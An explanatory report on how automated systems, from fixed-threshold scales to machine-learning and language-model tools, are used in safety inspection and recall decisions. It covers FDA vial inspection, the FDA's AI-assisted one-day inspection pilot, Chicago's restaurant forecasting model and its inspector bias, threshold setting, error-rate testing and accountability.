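# Automated AI Decisions on Safety Inspection and Product Recall, and Who Answers for Their Failures

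## What do inspection and recall decisions involve, and what does it mean to delegate them?

Inspection means checking an item, a piece of infrastructure or a site against a safety or quality requirement. In a recall, a company withdraws or repairs products it has already sold, or warns the people who have them, because of a problem that inspection missed. Inspectors, engineers and officials once made nearly all of these decisions. Manufacturers, railways and regulators now delegate some of them to automated systems, which have little in common technically. Many compare a measurement with a fixed limit and don't learn from data. Others use machine learning, in which a program works out rules from examples, and some use language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can sort or summarize reports.

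A single faulty product can pass through several of these decisions, each made by different people. One example is a vial of injectable medicine, sold in the United States, that contains too little liquid.

### From the filling line to the complaint file

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats the volume on a vial's label as a minimum. Some liquid always stays behind in the glass, so manufacturers fill each vial slightly over that volume (FDA, *Allowable Excess Volume and Labeled Vial Fill Size*, 2015). In *MAPP 5019.1 Allowable Excess Volume/Content in Injectable Drug and Biological Products*, Wang (2022) gives the example of a 5.0 mL vial, which should hold 5.3 to 5.8 mL. If it holds less, the patient may get too small a dose, or the nurse may have to open a second vial. If it holds more, someone may pool the leftovers into another dose and contaminate it. Suppose a partly blocked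 needle on the filling line puts only 4.6 mL into one vial.

The first check takes place on the production line, where a scale can catch the missing liquid by comparing the container's weight with a fixed limit. Visual inspection follows. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* (Mahler, Folzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual routine for sterile drugs. Operators or machines inspect every closed container and remove the rejects, and staff often check a sample of the remainder to see whether the inspection worked. A company must validate a machine against manual inspection before using it for this work.

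People still decide beforehand what counts as a defect and how serious it is, and they disagree. Mahler and colleagues cite a survey of 13 manufacturers in which 38% classed every visible particle as a critical defect, 38% classed every particle as a major defect, the less serious class, and the rest divided particles between the two. In the sample check, a typical limit is 0.04% of units for critical defects and 0.65% for major ones, so one company's limit for the same particle may be sixteen times as strict as its competitor's.

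After the vial passes inspection, someone still has to release the batch for sale. The federal rules for drug factories, eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), give that authority to a quality control unit inside the company. The unit reviews the production records before release, and laboratory tests must show that the batch meets its specifications. The company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy, such as a yield outside the expected range, and include other batches that may have the same fault. If a needle had underfilled several hundred vials, the unit might discover it at this stage because medicine would be left over at the end of the run. The rules also let computers and other automatic equipment do much of the work, provided that the company checks the equipment on a written schedule. Some steps, such as cleaning machinery, normally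 require one person to do the work and a second to check it. If automatic equipment does the work, only one person is needed, to check that it was done properly.

Since fiscal year 2005, the FDA has ranked drug plants for inspection with a scoring model, described in its *Understanding CDER's Risk-Based Site Selection Model* (2018). The score reflects the time since the last inspection, the plant's record, the number of patients exposed to its products, whether those products must be sterile, and warning signs such as earlier recalls. Agency staff choose and weight these factors using past data and expert judgment, and review them every year. The manual describes a weighted score rather than machine learning. One office runs the model and checks the list, and another sends out the investigators. A plant that has never had a routine inspection goes on the list whatever its score.

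By now the vial may be in a hospital. A pharmacist who notices the low level can complain to the manufacturer or report the problem to MedWatch, the FDA's system for collecting reports of harm from drugs. At the company, the quality control unit must review any complaint about a possible failure to meet specifications and decide whether to investigate. If it decides not to, the file must state the reason and name the person who decided. At the FDA, MedWatch reports that seem to concern manufacturing quality go to the office that runs the site model. Its staff evaluate each report individually, and the reports also feed into the model. If somebody misreads a complaint as a failure of the treatment, nobody investigates the batch and the factory's risk score stays lower than it should be.

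### Who decides on a recall

In the United States, the company usually decides whether to recall a product. The FDA prefers this because manufacturers and distributors can see what is happening to their products as it happens and respond quickly, according to Mettler's *Modernizing the Recall Process for a Healthier America*. The FDA could not order a recall of most medicines anyway. It can order recalls of foods, medical devices, cosmetics, tobacco and certain biological products. Among other drugs, it can order recalls only of controlled substances, and only where serious harm or death is reasonably probable, as an agency official explains in FDA's *Understanding Drug Recalls with Dr. Ileana Elder*.

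Companies have less freedom over recalls than the word "voluntary" suggests. Under the rule in Chan Robles' *Food and Drug Administration-requested recall*, the FDA can ask for a recall when a product poses a risk of illness or injury, the company has not acted, and public health requires action. A company that refuses may face seizure of its inventory or a court injunction. Manufacturers typically recall defective batches to avoid these measures, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* (2010).

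The company also proposes how far the recall should reach, and under the regulation that FindLaw reproduces, it need not wait for the FDA's review before it starts. The FDA then evaluates the hazard for itself. Its staff consider how likely and how severe the harm is, who takes the drug, and whether an ordinary user would notice the fault. They assign the recall to one of three classes, which the FDA's *Drug recall information for consumers, health care professionals and industry* pairs with a usual reach:

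| Class | Hazard | Usual reach |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reasonable probability of serious harm | Consumers |
| II | Temporary harm, or a remote chance of serious harm | Retailers, including pharmacies |
| III | Harm unlikely | Wholesalers |

Filling errors in injectable drugs can lead to recalls, but even dangerous ones do not always. Ben Venue Laboratories, an Ohio manufacturer, recalled 1 mL vials of octreotide, a synthetic hormone, because underfilled vials might have gone out to customers, according to Consumer Recalls USA's *Ben Venue Laboratories Inc recalls Octreotide Acetate Injection*. Some of Hospira's prefilled injection cartridges, including ones of the opioid hydromorphone, may have held at least twice the intended amount, enough to risk an overdose. Healthcare Packaging's *Hydromorphone Hydrochloride Injection 1 MG/ML* reports that the FDA instead recommended that pharmacists and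 other staff check the cartridges by eye, since overfilling was visible.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers vehicles and their equipment. It investigates patterns of complaints and can order a recall, though manufacturers start most vehicle recalls themselves, sometimes after NHTSA has begun an inquiry. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers household goods such as toys and appliances. Companies must report dangerous defects to the CPSC by a legal deadline. The agency normally negotiates a recall with the company, but it can seek to compel one through a formal hearing. In the European Union, national authorities can order recalls of consumer goods, and they share warnings through Safety Gate, the European Commission's rapid alert system. National medicines agencies oversee drug recalls there, and a "qualified person" at the manufacturer or importer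 must certify each batch before release.

### Missed defects and false rejections

Whoever makes these decisions can err in two ways. A missed defect is a defective item that passes inspection, and a false rejection is a good item that fails it.

A hypothetical example shows why reducing one type of error usually increases the other. A sensor measures the liquid in each vial, and its readings scatter around the true volume in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 mL, so about two-thirds fall within 0.1 mL of the truth. The minimum is 5.3 mL. One vial holds 5.25 mL and should fail, while another holds 5.35 mL and should pass. If the machine rejects every reading below 5.3 mL, it passes the bad vial 31% of the time and rejects the good one equally often. A cautious manufacturer might raise the threshold to 5.4 mL. The machine then passes the bad vial only 7% of the time but rejects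 the good one 69% of the time. To reduce both errors at once, the manufacturer needs a better sensor. With half the scatter and the original threshold, each error rate falls to 16%. The vial with 4.6 mL would fail under any of these settings, because the trade-off mainly affects vials close to the minimum.

This trade-off holds for a given instrument and kind of item. A poorly suited instrument can often make both kinds of error. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024) tested an automated inspector at a hospital in Lyon. The device spins a vial, records 40 images and looks for objects that move against a fixed background. The team gave it 16 vials, some clean and some containing glass particles, stopper fragments or fibers. With 50 mL vials, it passed defective ones in 23% of checks and rejected good ones in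 22%. With 10 mL vials, the figures were 95% and 42%. Three technicians who examined the same vials by eye made no errors. The test covered one machine and 16 vials, so the percentages do not apply to automated inspection in general. The machine also failed to detect the liquid level in empty vials and could confuse it with scratches in the glass, a weakness directly relevant to inspecting an underfilled vial.

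Both errors also occur later in the chain. Investigators can skip a bad factory or spend a week in a good one. A recall can come too late, or it can frighten patients into giving up a medicine they need. The FDA warns that stopping a recalled drug is sometimes more harmful than continuing to take it. Making every decision stricter therefore would not by itself make the whole chain safe.

### Five degrees of delegation

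Delegation means letting an automated system make a decision that a person used to make. This includes the common situation in which a person still signs the form but the software has already determined its contents.

In the mildest form of delegation, the system advises an inspector. Klein (2026), who works for the vendor Zetamotion, describes machine-learning software of this kind in *Automated Visual Inspection*. The software highlights a suspicious region in an image and may recommend pass, fail or review, and the inspector can confirm or correct the result.

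A system that filters determines which cases reach a person. For example, software might sort complaints for the vial's manufacturer, forwarding those that look like quality defects and filing the rest. A person would then read the pharmacist's note about the low level only if the software ranked it high enough. Advice can also turn into filtering without an announcement. Klein recommends that inspectors concentrate on uncertain cases, but if they do, they stop seeing the parts that the system has passed with confidence and won't catch any defects it missed in them.

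Some systems' decisions take effect unless a person objects. The FDA's ranked list of drug plants works roughly this way. Investigators visit the listed plants unless their office asks to remove one, and the office that runs the model removes it only after confirming a reason, such as a recent inspection or the plant going out of business.

When a system decides alone, its decision takes effect before anyone reviews it. A scale that pushes an underweight vial off the line relies on a simple measurement. Jambon and colleagues describe a routine for hospital-made injections in which each vial is inspected either twice by trained operators or once by a machine, so no person has to examine the vials that go through the machine. After their test, they recommended adding a human inspection.

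Finally, a system can choose where people inspect. In April 2026 the FDA began a pilot of one-day visits to lower-risk sites, and it had completed about 46 by late that month (FDA, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *FDA Launches Pilot for Single Day Drug Facility Screenings* (2026) quoted Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, as saying that these were facilities "that our AI is identifying as low risk". The agency's announcement doesn't mention AI, only criteria such as product type and past inspection results. Makary may have meant machine learning, a language model or a weighted score like the older one. Investigators can extend a visit if they find something wrong, but a plant that the system wrongly marks as low-risk gets a shorter visit, which is less likely to reveal the mistake.

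These degrees of delegation can overlap. The FDA's older site model, for example, directs investigators' attention and also produces a list that stands unless somebody objects. A greater degree of delegation is not necessarily more dangerous. An accurate scale that decides alone may well be safer than a complaint filter when nobody samples the complaints it discards.

### Accountability, liability and blame

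When people ask who was responsible for one of these decisions going wrong, they may be asking about accountability, liability or moral blame. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate for harm. Moral blame is the judgment that someone acted wrongly when they knew better or should have. If the scale on the filling line failed in a way that no reasonable check would have caught, the manufacturer would still have to explain why it released the batch, and might have to pay the injured patient, even though nobody there deserved blame.

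## Which of these decisions are automated systems now making?

On production lines, machines pass or reject individual items without waiting for a person. Some compare a measurement with a fixed limit, like a scale that weighs each vial. Others use machine learning to interpret images, as Ford's camera systems do during vehicle assembly. Railways also run automated equipment over their track to look for faults. People at the company still decide beforehand what counts as a defect and where to set the threshold. In drug factories, the quality control unit also still decides whether to release a batch. The FDA has sent one drug manufacturer, Purolea, a warning letter partly about its reliance on AI. Outsiders can seldom judge how well these systems work, because companies rarely publish their thresholds or the rate at which defects get through.

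More evidence exists on how government agencies choose which sites to inspect, although the newest American example is poorly documented.

### The FDA's one-day inspections

At the Food and Drug Law Institute's annual conference on May 6, 2026, Marty Makary announced the FDA's pilot of one-day inspections, which were already under way. According to *Makary announces one-day inspection pilot for low-risk facilities* (Eglovitch, 2026), he said that an AI tool would help identify low-risk facilities and that the agency would make more one-day visits in the United States and abroad.

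The FDA's one-day visits cover food, biological products, drugs, medical devices and clinical research. *FDA's New Oversight Tool* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, explains that the agency uses them only for routine surveillance. It still sends investigators for several days before approving a product, and it still gives complex or higher-risk plants standard inspections. Investigators on a one-day visit record any violations on the same form as in a standard inspection, and they need not tell the company on arrival that they plan to stay only one day.

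*One Day at a Time* (Richardson and Snow, 2026) found no detailed protocol for the one-day visits and no minimum number of systems that investigators must cover. A standard drug inspection must cover at least four of a factory's six systems (quality; facilities and equipment; materials; production; packaging and labeling; and laboratory controls), and an abbreviated inspection must cover at least two.

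Most of the about 46 visits completed by late April ended with no action, and investigators extended some after finding significant problems. The FDA did not say how many visits were in either group or break down the total by product type. Makary resigned soon after the announcement, but the agency gave no sign that it would change the pilot, according to Foley & Lardner's *FDA's One-Day Inspectional Assessments Pilot* (2026). The pilot was due to run through September 30, the end of the fiscal year, and the agency does not appear to have published any later results. Elizabeth Miller, the FDA's head of inspections, and a colleague wrote in an August article published by the FDA (2026) that the agency conducted more than 17,000 inspections in fiscal year 2025. The 46 visits equal less than 0.3% of that number.

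It is hard to judge the AI from the early results. Richardson and Snow point out that a run of clean visits could mean the system sorts factories well, or only that the factories were low-risk to begin with. To tell which, the FDA would need to make the same kind of visit to factories it had picked another way, such as at random. A clean result could also mean the investigator ran out of time before finding a fault.

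The FDA plans to judge the pilot by the length of the visits, the share that investigators extend, and how useful the findings are for later decisions about risk. None of these measures would reveal a serious problem that a one-day visit missed. The agency could look for such problems by fully inspecting a random sample of the factories that had just passed a short inspection.

Makary argued that the pilot's shorter visits let the agency see more factories, which on balance makes the public safer. This is plausible if the short visits go to places that would otherwise wait years for an investigator, but less so if they replace longer inspections. The FDA describes them as an addition to those inspections, but it has not published the figures needed to check.

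### Who makes the choice?

At the same conference, Sridhar Mantha, the FDA's acting chief information officer, summed up the agency's policy by saying that AI "is an assistant at FDA, but it is not a decision maker", according to Lachman Consultants (2026). This is in some tension with Makary's remark, reported by Bloomberg Law, that "our AI" was identifying the low-risk sites.

Both statements could be accurate. If staff choose from a list that the AI has drawn up, they make the final choice, but only among the factories the AI has selected for a possible shorter visit. How much the staff still decide depends on whether they can see the reasons for a rating and how often they reject one. The FDA has not published either detail. Richardson and Snow add that the agency has not named the tool, listed the data it uses or explained where it draws the line between low and higher risk. By contrast,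 the manual for the agency's older scoring model lists the factors and sets out when staff may remove a factory from the list.

Lawyers at King & Spalding suspect that the tool is Elsa, the FDA's internal assistant, which uses a language model. They base this on the agency's earlier statements that Elsa helps identify high-priority inspection targets, and on a new version, released on the day of the announcement, that can look for trends in factories' quality records. The FDA has not confirmed that the tool is Elsa. Staff can use Elsa with HALO, a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources, so they no longer have to upload documents by hand.

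According to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), officials said they also use AI to redact confidential information, help assess how toxic a substance is, and, in a pilot on shrimp, look for signs of fraud. Another use involves warning letters about drug advertising. Steven Musser, a senior food official, said that an inspection run entirely by AI was still theoretical. He warned that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing which studies were done well, and that its answers can change from one query to the next. If a tool with such changeable answers rated factories, the same plant might get a one-day visit or a full inspection depending on when someone ran the query.

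### Chicago's restaurant forecast

Chicago published far more about its system. The city's health department inspects more than 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses, most twice a year, and in 2015 it began using a machine-learning model to help decide which to visit first. The model, a logistic regression, adds up weighted facts about a business, such as its past violations and the time since its last inspection, and converts the total into a probability that inspectors will find at least one critical violation. A critical violation is an immediate health hazard, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature.

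The model produced only the scores. According to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019), the department's director of food protection considered them along with other information when drawing up the schedule, and the inspectors did not see the scores. The city released the code and training data, which allowed outsiders to check its work.

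To test the model, the city took about 1,600 inspections from September and October 2014 and reordered them on paper, with the highest scores first. City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting* reports that in the new order, inspectors would have reached 69% of the businesses with critical violations in the first half of the work, compared with 55% in the order they actually used. They would have found the violations about seven and a half days earlier on average.

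This calculation assumes that a restaurant with a violation on October 20 would also have had it on September 5. Kannan and colleagues doubted that this was always true, since violations involving temperature are more common in summer. The results also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 25 days, and the new schedule would have delayed some visits to businesses that had violations.

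A larger problem concerned the inspectors. The city sorted them into six groups by how often they cited critical violations, and it gave the model the group of each restaurant's inspector. (Kannan and colleagues say this was the inspector from the previous visit, while a later study says it was the inspector for the visit being scored.) The strictest group cited critical violations in 41% of inspections and the most lenient in about 2%. The model gave these groups weights of 1.555 and −1.306. In a logistic regression, a difference in weights multiplies the odds by *e* raised to that difference, so a restaurant linked to the strictest group had about 17 times the odds of an otherwise identical one linked to the most lenient. A critical violation at the last inspection, with a weight of 0.427, multiplied the odds by only about one and a half.

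As a result, the model placed all 99 restaurants linked to the strictest group among the first 234 visits. Inspectors had cited 43 of the 99, so the model forecast citations well. But a citation depends on the inspector as well as the kitchen. Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections*, looked at restaurants that more than one group had inspected and concluded that the inspectors, not the restaurants, accounted for the gap in citation rates.

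Each inspector works in a limited part of the city, so the model also favored some neighborhoods over others. Singh and colleagues repeated the city's simulation over 16 periods of 60 days. Inspectors would have found critical violations faster than average in four of Chicago's nine regions and more slowly in the other five, with a delay of at least ten days in two of them. Much of the gain in the favored regions came from moving all their inspections forward, including those that would find nothing. Retraining the model in four ways reduced the disparity somewhat. It was simpler and more effective to hide the inspector's group when calculating the scores, or to use the scores only to reorder each inspector's own list.

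Whether the model helped in practice is still uncertain. Kannan and colleagues examined about 67,000 inspections from 2010 to 2018. They reasoned that if the department was catching hazards earlier, inspectors answering complaints should find no more violations than before. Inspectors found more violations on both complaint visits and routine visits. Restaurants opening and closing could explain the increase, or better training could have made inspectors stricter. Health department staff told the researchers that they had changed the inspection program after feedback from the state. In July 2018 the city replaced its food code, including the categories of violation that the model had learned to predict. It is unclear whether Chicago still uses the model.

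### Predicting injuries instead of citations

The evidence is better for workplace safety, because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose workplaces at random for some inspections. If injuries later differed between the eligible workplaces it inspected and those it did not, the inspections were probably the cause. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

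They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. They compared sending inspectors where the model predicted the most injuries with sending them where it predicted a visit would prevent the most. These may be different workplaces, since an inspector can do little about some dangerous work. The second approach could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual choices, and the first nearly as many as the second. An agency might therefore get most of the benefit by predicting only where injuries will occur, which is simpler.

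Both models predict harm to workers, so an inspector's strictness doesn't distort the target as it did in Chicago. But the doubling is an estimate of what would have happened, and it comes from workplaces in the random program. Johnson and colleagues examine in an appendix whether the results also apply to other workplaces. OSHA had not taken up the idea by February 2024, when Johnson, Levine and Toffel urged it to do so in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024).

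### What nobody learns from a site that nobody visits

OSHA's random choices also solved a problem most agencies face once they let a model pick their targets, which is that they can check the model's ratings only at the sites they inspect. If the model wrongly rates a site as safe and nobody goes, no record shows the mistake.

Suppose an agency has 1,000 factories and its model marks 200 as high-risk. Inspectors visit only those 200 and find serious faults in 60, or 30%. The agency's records don't show how many faulty factories the model missed. If eight of the other 800 have serious faults, the model led inspectors to 88% of the faulty factories, but if 80 do, it led them to only 43%.

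The agency could find out by also visiting 50 of the 800, chosen at random. If five of the 50 had serious faults, its best estimate for the whole group would be 80. With a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere between about 27 and 175, but the result would still rule out a total of eight. Inspectors would have to make 50 visits to factories where they expect to find little wrong, and an agency short of staff may be reluctant to do that.

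The problem can grow if the agency retrains the model on its own inspections. A factory that nobody visits never acquires a bad record, so the model keeps rating it as safe. Chicago had some protection against this because its model changed only the order of visits, and inspectors eventually went to every restaurant. But Kannan and colleagues noted that the model's forecasts could still be self-fulfilling, because an inspector who noticed that a restaurant was scheduled early might guess why and look harder.

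The FDA's one-day visits fall somewhere in between, since an investigator does go to the factory, but only briefly. The agency plans to use the results to improve its risk models. Richardson and Snow infer that "the AI gets smarter with every visit." That would be true of faults an investigator can find in a day, such as a factory making products it hasn't registered. If a fault takes longer to find, the visit adds a clean result to the factory's record and may reinforce a wrong rating.

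### Finding the signs that lead to a recall

Recall decisions start from evidence that something has already gone wrong, and software can help people notice it. Chicago tested one such system, FINDER, which combined Google users' searches for food poisoning symptoms with their locations to flag restaurants. Between November 2016 and March 2017, inspectors found violations at 52% of the 132 restaurants it flagged, compared with 23% of those they visited routinely. Kannan and colleagues caution against using these figures to rank the two methods, because routine inspections have to cover every restaurant and can prevent illness, whereas FINDER could flag a restaurant only after people had begun to feel ill.

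For medicines, the main evidence is adverse-event reports, in which patients, doctors and companies describe harm that a drug may have caused. Eglovitch reports that the FDA has merged seven of its reporting systems into one, and Turow writes that the agency now applies AI to the reports. She doesn't say whether the software sorts, summarizes or ranks them. This matters because a report ranked near the bottom may wait a long time before anyone reads it.

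Regulators have long used an older method that needs no machine learning. They compare how often a problem appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all the others. If 40 of 2,000 reports about an injectable drug (2%) mention an underfilled vial, compared with 500 of 100,000 reports about other drugs (0.5%), the ratio is four. A common rule flags any ratio of at least two if there are at least three reports and chance is an unlikely explanation. A person then reads the reports to see whether they come from the same batch. The method has well-known weaknesses. News coverage of a drug can prompt many reports and raise the ratio without any change in the product, and a fault that most patients never notice may produce no reports.

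Vehicle manufacturers must regularly send NHTSA counts of warranty claims and complaints, along with reports of deaths and injuries. A program can easily spot a rising count, but somebody must first put each claim in the right category. General Motors recalled millions of cars in 2014 because a faulty ignition switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate, found that its staff had for years treated the stalling as a customer convenience issue rather than a safety issue. Software trained on their decisions would have learned to sort new complaints the same way. A language model reading the owners' own descriptions might have done better if instructed to look for danger rather than for the company's usual categories.

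Under US procedures, people at the company normally make the separate decision to recall, and FDA staff decide when the recall is complete. Neither Turow nor Lachman Consultants mentions starting, limiting or closing a recall among the uses of AI that FDA officials described in May 2026. A drug company must name the person who decided against investigating a complaint, but only once someone has recognized the complaint as a possible quality failure. The company may leave that first judgment to software.

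## How does an automated inspector reach a verdict, and how is its error rate measured?

An automated inspector converts a reading or an image into a score, then compares the score with a threshold to accept or reject the item. For the scale on a filling line, the score is the weight, and an engineer can write the rule in one line and check it with reference weights. Photographs are harder to score because no single pixel shows whether a part is cracked.

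### From image to score

Fixed rules can still work on images when the fault involves size or position. *Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes a robot that the German railway Deutsche Bahn is developing to photograph the undersides of high-speed trains. According to the paper, conventional image software can usually detect when a part deviates from its intended dimensions, but dents, cracks, tears and discoloration are more difficult. Engineers may use machine learning for those faults.

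One approach is to train a model on labeled defects. People mark the scratches in many photographs, and training adjusts the model until its marks match theirs. *Multi-View Camera Perception System for Variant-Aware Autonomous Vehicle Inspection and Defect Detection* (Kulkarni, Jha and Kachhoria, 2025) describes a car inspection system built mostly from models of this kind. When a car breaks a light beam, 11 cameras photograph it at once. Each photograph goes to models with particular tasks, such as finding the rear wiper or outlining dents, and a language model reads the name on the badge. The system counts a part as present if the highest confidence score from the cameras assigned to it exceeds a threshold. Fixed rules then compare the parts found with the list for that car's identification number. The car passes only if no part is missing or extra and the damage model has found no damage.

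Taking the highest score helps when something blocks one camera's view. It also means that a car with no wiper can pass because of a single false detection.

Kulkarni and colleagues used more than 25,000 images, some from a carmaker's production line and some from public collections, and kept a tenth of them for testing. The final verdict was right for 93% of vehicles, and the system missed 13.5% of defects. Without the damage model, it missed about 30% of defects, yet the share of correct verdicts rose to 97%. Perhaps the damage model rejected some cars that were labelled good in the reference data. The paper gives no false-rejection rate, so a carmaker could not tell from it how many good cars would need to be inspected again.

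Training on labeled defects requires plenty of defects, and most of Deutsche Bahn's inspection images show nothing wrong. Walter and Hegemann consider it infeasible to collect and label enough faults. The alternative is to show a system only good items and have it flag anything that looks different. The method of Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, works in these steps:

1. A general-purpose vision network converts each small patch of a good item's image into a list of numbers, and the system stores a varied selection of these lists.
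2. When a new item arrives, the system converts its patches in the same way and measures how far each one is from its nearest match in storage. A patch unlike anything in storage gets a high score.
3. To set the threshold, the system scores some good images that it has held back, finds the value that 95% of the patch scores fall below, and multiplies it by about 1.3 to 1.5.

This threshold is based only on good items, so it gives the manufacturer some control over false rejections but no information about missed defects. To measure those, the manufacturer has to test the system on defective items.

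*Mahalanobis PatchCore* (Ferrari, Osmani and Lamma, 2026) reports such a test of a similar method, using images of ampoules and vials from commercial inspection. Some of the containers had particles in them, and others had too much or too little freeze-dried drug. Fixed rules struggle with some of these products because reflections and turbulence at the liquid's surface can hide a particle. The new method averaged 0.986 on a common ranking measure, the probability that a random defective item scores higher than a random good one.

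A system with a ranking figure of 0.986 can still miss many defective items, because that figure isn't an error rate. If the scores of good and defective items followed bell curves of equal width, the system would catch only about 78% of defective items when set to pass 99% of good ones.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the score is a probability *p* that the item is defective. Rejecting a good item costs *Cr*, and passing a bad one costs *Cm*. If the machine rejects the item, it makes a mistake only if the item is good, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *Cr*. If it passes the item, the expected cost is *p* × *Cm*. Rejecting is cheaper when

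*p* × *Cm* > (1 − *p*) × *Cr*, which rearranges to *p* > *Cr* / (*Cr* + *Cm*).

If a wrongly rejected vial costs $5 and a defective vial that reaches a patient costs $50,000, the machine should reject any vial whose probability of being defective is above 5/50,005, or about 1 in 10,000. It should therefore reject many vials that are almost certainly fine. The threshold depends heavily on what the company counts as a cost. A company that counted only a $500 refund and some paperwork would set it near 1 in 100.

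The formula also needs a true probability, which few systems produce. A distance from the nearest good patch is not a probability, and a neural network that reports a "confidence" of 0.9 may be right more or less than 90% of the time. A company can instead try several thresholds on items whose condition it already knows and compare the total costs.

Suppose a factory makes a million vials, of which 0.1% are defective, and its machine catches 98% of the defective vials and passes 99% of the good ones.

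| | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 defective vials | 980 | 20 |
| 999,000 good vials | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only about 9% of the rejected vials are defective, because good vials are so much more common that even a 1% error rate among them produces thousands of false rejections. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because the machine classifies 99% of the vials correctly, but a machine that passed every vial would classify 99.9% correctly.

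At the costs above, the 20 missed defects cost $1 million and the false rejections about $50,000. A lower threshold that caught 99% of defects but passed only 98% of good vials would cut the cost of missed defects to $500,000 and raise the cost of false rejections to about $100,000. The factory would discard nearly 10,000 more good vials but save about $450,000 overall.

### How many defects does a test need?

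Measuring a machine's miss rate requires running known defects through it. If the true miss rate is *m* and the defects are independent, the machine catches all *n* of them with probability (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *m* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A machine that catches 30 defects out of 30 could therefore still have a miss rate of about 10%. Supporting a claim that the machine misses no more than 1% of defects takes about 300 test defects with no misses, or about 475 with one miss.

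Aerospace engineers already use this reasoning for human inspectors. For parts whose fracture would be dangerous, NASA publishes standard flaw sizes that most certified inspectors should be able to detect at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. By the same formula, an inspector could demonstrate this by finding 29 out of 29 flaws of that size.

The defects must really be independent. Three hundred photographs of the same ten scratched vials are worth much less than photographs of 300 different ones. If 0.1% of production is defective, 300 defects will turn up in about 300,000 vials, and someone must find them without relying on the machine under test. Companies can instead damage good items on purpose or generate images of defects. Walter and Hegemann warn against using the same technique to make both the training images and the test images, since the model may learn to recognize traces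 of the technique and do better on the test than it would on real faults. (Draft EU rules for medicine factories would also require companies to keep test data separate from training data.)

The labels used to measure an inspector's errors can also be wrong. At Deutsche Bahn, maintenance staff will label the images using a written guide, and can answer "uncertain" instead of guessing. The railway also plans a trial in which workers and the machine inspect the same trains over a set period. Walter and Hegemann leave open how to score it. It isn't obvious that a fault found only by the machine should offset one found only by a worker. There is also little good data on how often workers miss faults.

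### An X-ray test on welds

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) went further and converted test results into costs. (ALARP is a British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable".) They trained a neural network on labeled X-rays of welds and tested it on 246 other X-rays.

| True condition | Test images | Passed as sound |
|---|---|---|
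| Sound | 77 | 72 |
| Cracked | 64 | 2 |
| Porous (containing gas pockets) | 45 | 7 |
| Incomplete penetration (weld metal missing from the joint) | 60 | 0 |

The model passed about 3% of the 64 cracked welds, but with so few examples, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true miss rate is about 9.5%. It missed no cases of incomplete penetration, but the upper limit for that defect is still about 5%.

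Di Francesco and colleagues then compared three ways of inspecting a weld. An inspector could examine every X-ray at £350 each, the model could decide alone, or the inspector could check only the welds the model classified as cracked or incompletely penetrated. A failure cost nearly £100,000 on average if it was caused by incomplete penetration, half as much if caused by a crack, and a tenth as much if caused by porosity. They assumed the inspector never made a mistake. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but it sets the hardest standard for the model.

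For a sound weld, the inspector cost £350, the model £93 and the combination £44. For a cracked weld, including repairs, the figures were £1,350, £3,156 and £3,441. The combination cost the most for cracked welds because the company paid for a second look at the cracks the model had caught, while nobody looked at the ones it had missed. If the three kinds of defect were equally common, the combination would be cheaper than having an inspector examine every weld only when more than about 84.5% of the welds were sound.

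None of these options changes the model's threshold. With the study's costs, the formula above would send a weld to the inspector whenever its chance of being cracked exceeded about 0.7%, which might catch some of the cracked welds that the model passed.

The model also cost about £1,150 more than the inspector on welds with incomplete penetration, even though it had missed none, because the calculation allows for the small test. In effect, it adds one imaginary image for each possible verdict, so zero misses in 60 becomes one in 64, and a 1 in 64 chance of a very expensive failure raises the expected cost. More testing could reduce that uncertainty. Di Francesco and colleagues calculate that learning the model's true reliability would be worth up to £5,107 for a project with 100 such welds.

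### Large flaws and small ones

A single miss rate doesn't show whether the missed cracks were small or large, so engineers often plot the probability of detecting a flaw against its size. According to the website of AFGROW, a crack-growth analysis program, the US Air Force prefers to estimate the whole curve, while NASA has qualified vendors by testing them on cracks of one fixed size.

Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted such a curve to a machine-learning model. They gave it 239 photographs of cracks whose lengths inspectors had marked on the steel, and recorded each as a hit or a miss. They set a very low threshold, 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the model missed 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images. They accepted the false alarms because a person could easily dismiss them.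 They then fitted a logistic regression, the kind of model Chicago used for its restaurants. For a crack *a* millimeters long, the probability of detection *p* follows

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −1.890 + 0.858 × ln(*a*).

The table compares this curve with two published curves for human inspectors, one from an experiment by Campbell and colleagues and the other from an industry recommendation by the certification company DNV GL.

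| Crack length | Model | Inspectors (Campbell) | Inspectors (DNV GL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 30 mm | 74% | 52% | 45% |
| 100 mm | 89% | 81% | 72% |
| 300 mm | 95% | more than 99% | 88% |

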